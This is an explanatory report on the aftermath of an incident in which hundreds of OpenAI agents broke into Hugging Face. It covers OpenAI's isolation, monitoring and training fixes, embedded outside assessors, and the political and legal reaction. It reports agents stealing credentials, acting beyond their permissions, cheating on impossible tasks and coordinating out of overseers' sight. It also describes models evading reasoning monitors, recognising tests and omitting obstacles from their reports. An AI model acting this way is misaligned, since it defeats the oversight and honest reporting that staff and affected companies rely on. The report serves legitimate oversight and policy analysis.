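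| Incident response | A 30-minute limit for deciding whether to pause after a severe alert | Rules on what to escalate, who must respond, and who can stop or restart a run; a company-wide tool for stopping tests |

#### Isolation

For high-risk work, the new rules also prohibit indirect routes to the internet, such as the one through the package server. OpenAI says it designed the system so that if agents take over any single machine or service, another barrier should still stop them.

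For a second barrier to add much protection, OpenAI will have to keep its credentials and administrators separate from those of the first. If agents have a 5% chance of getting past each barrier and the barriers fail independently, the chance of getting past both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But one theft can weaken several barriers at once. The credentials that agents stole on 19 July, for example, included some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

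#### The 30-minute rule

Under the plan, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes after being paged to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

An agent could therefore keep going for up to an hour after detection even if staff met both limits. That would still have been much faster than the response on 19 July, when staff took more than five and a half hours to start stopping the runs. A pause by 13:03 would have come almost three hours before agents took control of the machine that the package server ran on.

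On 27 June, staff confirmed what had set off the alert but let the run continue. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless someone can show that it is false. However, the June alert came from a network security tool, not from a monitor reading agents' reasoning, and the rule would have helped only if someone had rated the alert as severe.

#### Alignment training

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent worked on a task as well as whether it completed it. These graders reward an agent for correctly recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company is also building training tasks that teach agents to stay within their permissions when they find exposed credentials or encounter persuasive agents.

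These rewards are hard to set. Suppose that passing earns 1 point and stopping safely earns 0.3. An agent with an impossible task and a 10% chance of cheating successfully would score higher on average by stopping, because cheating earns an average of only 0.1. But an agent with a solvable task and a 20% chance of solving it honestly would also score higher by stopping. OpenAI can avoid this by rewarding agents for stopping only when a task is broken, but then its graders need to identify the broken tasks. Even ExploitGym's developers have only a rough estimate of which of its tasks are broken.

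OpenAI also doesn't say whether the new graders read the model's reasoning. If they penalize what the model writes there, it may learn to plan its cheating without writing about it, which would make the monitors less useful.

#### Incident response

In August, OpenAI had still only promised most of these changes. It wrote that a new protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. That would cover the message board, which staff saw in May and June but did not report to the leaders who handled the July outage. The protocol is also meant to define who can approve a restart. Whether to restart was the most important decision on 7 July.

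#### The pause in training

OpenAI had already taken the most costly step. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tested and strengthened its research systems. It also moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, while OpenAI ran smaller ones to look for signs of misbehaviour.

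OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the repairs. In August, no outside investigator had the job of checking whether the repairs worked.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Companies had often let outsiders test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The model behind most of the attack was never going to be released, so it would not have been tested this way. Apollo Research adds that testing a model alone cannot assess the many risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all uses of the model.

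In September, after Anthropic had pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for this work. One principle was that assessors should give OpenAI time to fix problems before publishing them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could exploit before they are fixed, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how a model was trained.

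Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

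| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, is planned |
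| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

METR's new terms are much closer to what it proposed in July. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can run saved versions of the model, read records from its training and design its own experiments. It could do none of this with the research model in August. But the new assessment covers a different subject, and nobody has announced a similar study of the model that led the July attack.

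Apollo Research will also examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, a question close to one that the August agreement left out. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

#### What the assessors cannot do

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's and that OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce can test at least one internal model but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, it could tell the board's safety committee, which will receive its complete findings, but not the public. Transluce can, however,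 publish which of its requests OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research has wider rights to publish, but it can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

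NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, on other gaps. She said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

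The lack of access to Slack matters especially for the July attack, because staff messages are the most likely place to learn why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. His conclusion seems right, at least for this first phase.

### Evidence on whether the fixes work

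In the most direct test so far, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal models. They found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to METR's summary, published on 22 October. This was a harder test than OpenAI's own check against recordings from July, because people were looking for ways around the system. It showed that OpenAI's monitors had weaknesses after the August plan, but not how likely a model would be to find them or try to use them.

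After a person began reviewing the alert about the agent that had contacted an outside chatbot, staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. If the 30-minute rule was already in effect and the alert counted as severe, that was five times as long as the rule allows.

OpenAI's new models show mixed results from its alignment training. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, and did about as well on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said in August that it wanted to teach its models to recognise a broken task and say so, which is almost the opposite. Instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, but the July agents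 had no such instructions.

The models' system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in another post, also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make the plan harder to assess. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, fewer improper actions in tests may not mean fewer in real work, and OpenAI is relying on the monitors to catch the ones that tests miss.

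None of these results comes from the conditions that produced the July attack, when hundreds of agents were stuck on impossible tasks for days. METR's assessment of the large training run may come closest, because METR can look for behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It would be especially useful to know whether agents in that run still left notes for one another when their official collaboration tool was off, and whether they stopped more often when a task was broken.

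## Public and political reaction

In late July, news reports attributed the attack to one or two AI agents. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, wrote about what "the agent" had done, under a heading that began "The AI didn’t know it was hacking". Transcript passages that came out in August contradicted that heading, since several agents had written that Hugging Face was outside their task. A month after the first reports, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported that hundreds of agents took part "instead of one or two". In September, Defense One led its story with agents that had disguised their actions and sacrificed themselves.

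Later accounts also contained mistakes. The day after the investigation came out, Jackson and Ford still wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, although the investigators thought most of the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) described agents planning to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the others. In the messages the investigators published, agents agreed to give up their runs to test ways of cheating, and there is no sign of decoys.

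### Hugging Face's demands

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI executives soon after the company admitted responsibility. On 25 July he called publicly for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He wrote that the attack was unprecedented and "deserves an unprecedented response". He wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them, and he asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences.

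OpenAI said in a statement the same day that it was carrying out a thorough review with outside advisers and its own Safety and Security Committee. It is not known to have answered the request for $100 million. It did more to provide the openness Delangue wanted, publishing a long technical report in August and letting outsiders publish theirs, but both reports leave out details and the full transcripts are still private.

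### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN reported the letter as a call to slow AI down. Fortune (2026) reported more accurately that the signatories wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary.

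A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Fortune counted more than 1,200 a day later, and Willison reported 1,324 in early August. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the letter's warnings that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The quoted passages do not mention OpenAI's agents or Hugging Face, so the letter does not seem to cite the attack. CNN connected the letter to the attack because OpenAI had admitted responsibility only a week earlier.

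The attack may have persuaded some employees to sign, but the letter is poor evidence of that. OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the letter was not a revolt against the signatories' employers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing AI as models become more capable was "in everyone's interest".

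### Alarm in both parties

On 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing. This was the first joint demand from Congress. In their letter, they wrote that they were concerned that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

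On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law" and told it to preserve its records (State attorneys general, 2026). All fifteen were Republicans, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, said they also wanted OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop such tests until it could show that it had them under control. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

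Forty-two attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI before the attack, so their investigation cannot have been a reaction to it. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) dates their subpoena to 12 June, almost a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (The Next Web, 2026) nevertheless lists the investigation as part of the pressure on OpenAI over the attack.

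In August, Greg Casar of Texas and 18 other House Democrats asked the Speaker to schedule public hearings where AI chief executives would testify under oath. They wrote that the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "may be the canary in the coal mine", Common Dreams reported.

In the second week of September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He called it "reckless" that the company had not done more once its staff knew what the agents were doing, according to *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026). The same week, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Altman "with serious alarm" and asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment.

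Senators Hawley and Blumenthal objected to the limits on the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Hawley complained that the investigators "had limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had given them data for only a limited period.

Other events added to their alarm. That same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Hawley's letter cited Anthropic researchers who saw more than a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Blumenthal's letter relied partly on the more recent discovery of nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He wrote that the researchers who found the posts suggested OpenAI had known about them by June.

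### Different remedies

Politicians disagreed much more about what to do. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, said it was "irresponsible for society to allow [AI companies] to move forward" (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five state legislators called such incidents "a warning shot to us all". At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

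| Who | Proposed remedy | What it might have changed in July |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley (Republican) | Developers pay for damage their AI causes | Might have made OpenAI more careful beforehand |
| Blumenthal (Democrat) | Mandatory independent audits | Might have exposed the message board in May or June, if auditors could examine internal models |
| Senator Chris Van Hollen (Democrat) | Federal cybersecurity agencies get immediate access to information for assessing OpenAI's models | Similar, if the access covered research prototypes |
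| Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | A ban on "superintelligent AI", and a pause in advanced AI until a regulator has set safety rules | A pause before 11 June could have kept OpenAI from training the research model |
| Five state legislators | AI companies agree on a pace of development that outsiders can verify | Depends on the terms, since slower development does not by itself isolate agents |
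| Fifteen attorneys general (Republicans) | OpenAI stops such tests until it can run them safely | Would have prevented the attack, but delayed finding out what the models could do |

*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley wants to hold AI developers to product-liability standards. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that companies may already be liable under laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires proof that a person intended the act. Ohm suggested strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, meaning a company would pay even if it was not careless. That rule would not have covered the July attack unless a court counted Hugging Face as critical infrastructure.

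The sharpest disagreement at the hearing was about China, and it did not follow party lines. Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted better safeguards but opposed a halt, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried that slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its own economy. President Trump has also opposed slowing AI development because of China.

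OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules earlier in September. According to The Next Web, its proposal would require companies to give written notice when a model gets around security controls. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised the concern at the hearing that many incidents may never become public, and the proposed rule would help with that. The rule would have been most useful in July if it had also covered agents that get around controls inside their own company, since OpenAI's agents had done that weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

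### Inquiries, bills and lawsuits

Congress has questioned OpenAI but is not known to have passed any law in response. Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents, and Blumenthal set a deadline of 24 September. A senator's letter does not legally oblige a company to reply. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the letters by pointing to the company's "extensive investigation" and its published report, but OpenAI is not known to have published answers to either senator. According to Hawley, Altman declined an invitation to the September hearing.

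In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a Brennan Center for Justice paper published the day before the hearing, Toh (2026) urged the government to look at systemic failures with regulation in mind. Hawley asked for OpenAI's internal communications, which could show who approved the restart of testing in July, but the company has not made any public.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill in September. Blumenthal argued that the attack showed the need for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require independent audits. Lawmakers from both parties had also backed an emergency shutdown bill, which the Russian news site АПН described on 24 July in *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to switch off or restrict a model after a loss of control that caused at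 least 10 deaths or more than $100 million in damage, or if the model tried to conceal its shutdown mechanisms.

The July attack would probably not have met any of those conditions. Nobody died, no published estimate puts the damage near $100 million, and the agents are not known to have interfered with a shutdown mechanism. A law with these thresholds might therefore not apply to the attack that many politicians cite as their main reason for wanting new laws.

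Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, alleging that the company violated the state's law on access to computers. The group wants the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling is publicly known.

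Hugging Face reported the attack to the police in July, but no criminal charges are known to have followed. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini that month.

The clearest legal consequence outside the United States is in the European Union, where The Next Web reports that the attack falls under the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, which "a small office" would enforce. No report from OpenAI under the Act or formal European investigation is publicly known.

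### What polls asked

No known poll has asked about the Hugging Face attack by name. The closest is a British survey by YouGov, which asked about AI systems that gain unauthorised access to the internet and other organisations' computers during internal testing. That description fits the OpenAI case and some of Anthropic's. YouGov's summary omits the sample size and interview dates.

| Who bears the most responsibility? | Share of Britons |
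|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI | 56% |
| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
| The company whose systems were breached | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

YouGov also asked which rules should be in place. Legal liability for companies had 64% support, stricter government regulation of testing 61%, independent audits before deployment 42%, and industry self-regulation 24%. These figures add up to 191%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, and the 58% who did not choose audits did not necessarily oppose them.

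American polls from the autumn asked about AI in general:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
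- Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on 8 October that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

These results suggest broad public support for politicians who call for oversight, but they do not show that the attack caused it. By September, people had also heard about Coxon's resignation, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. Many people were worried about their jobs, and Americans in the AP-NORC poll were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. To measure the attack's effect, pollsters would have to repeat a question they had asked before July and compare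 people who had heard of the attack with people who had not.

The polls are even weaker evidence of how dangerous the agents are. The 73% in the Quinnipiac poll is the share of people who are concerned, which doesn't measure how likely AI is to threaten human survival. Most respondents know about the agents only from the news, and for a while news reports misstated the number of attackers by several hundred. The politicians had better information, but much of it came from the same two August reports, so their agreement across party lines adds little to the evidence in those reports.
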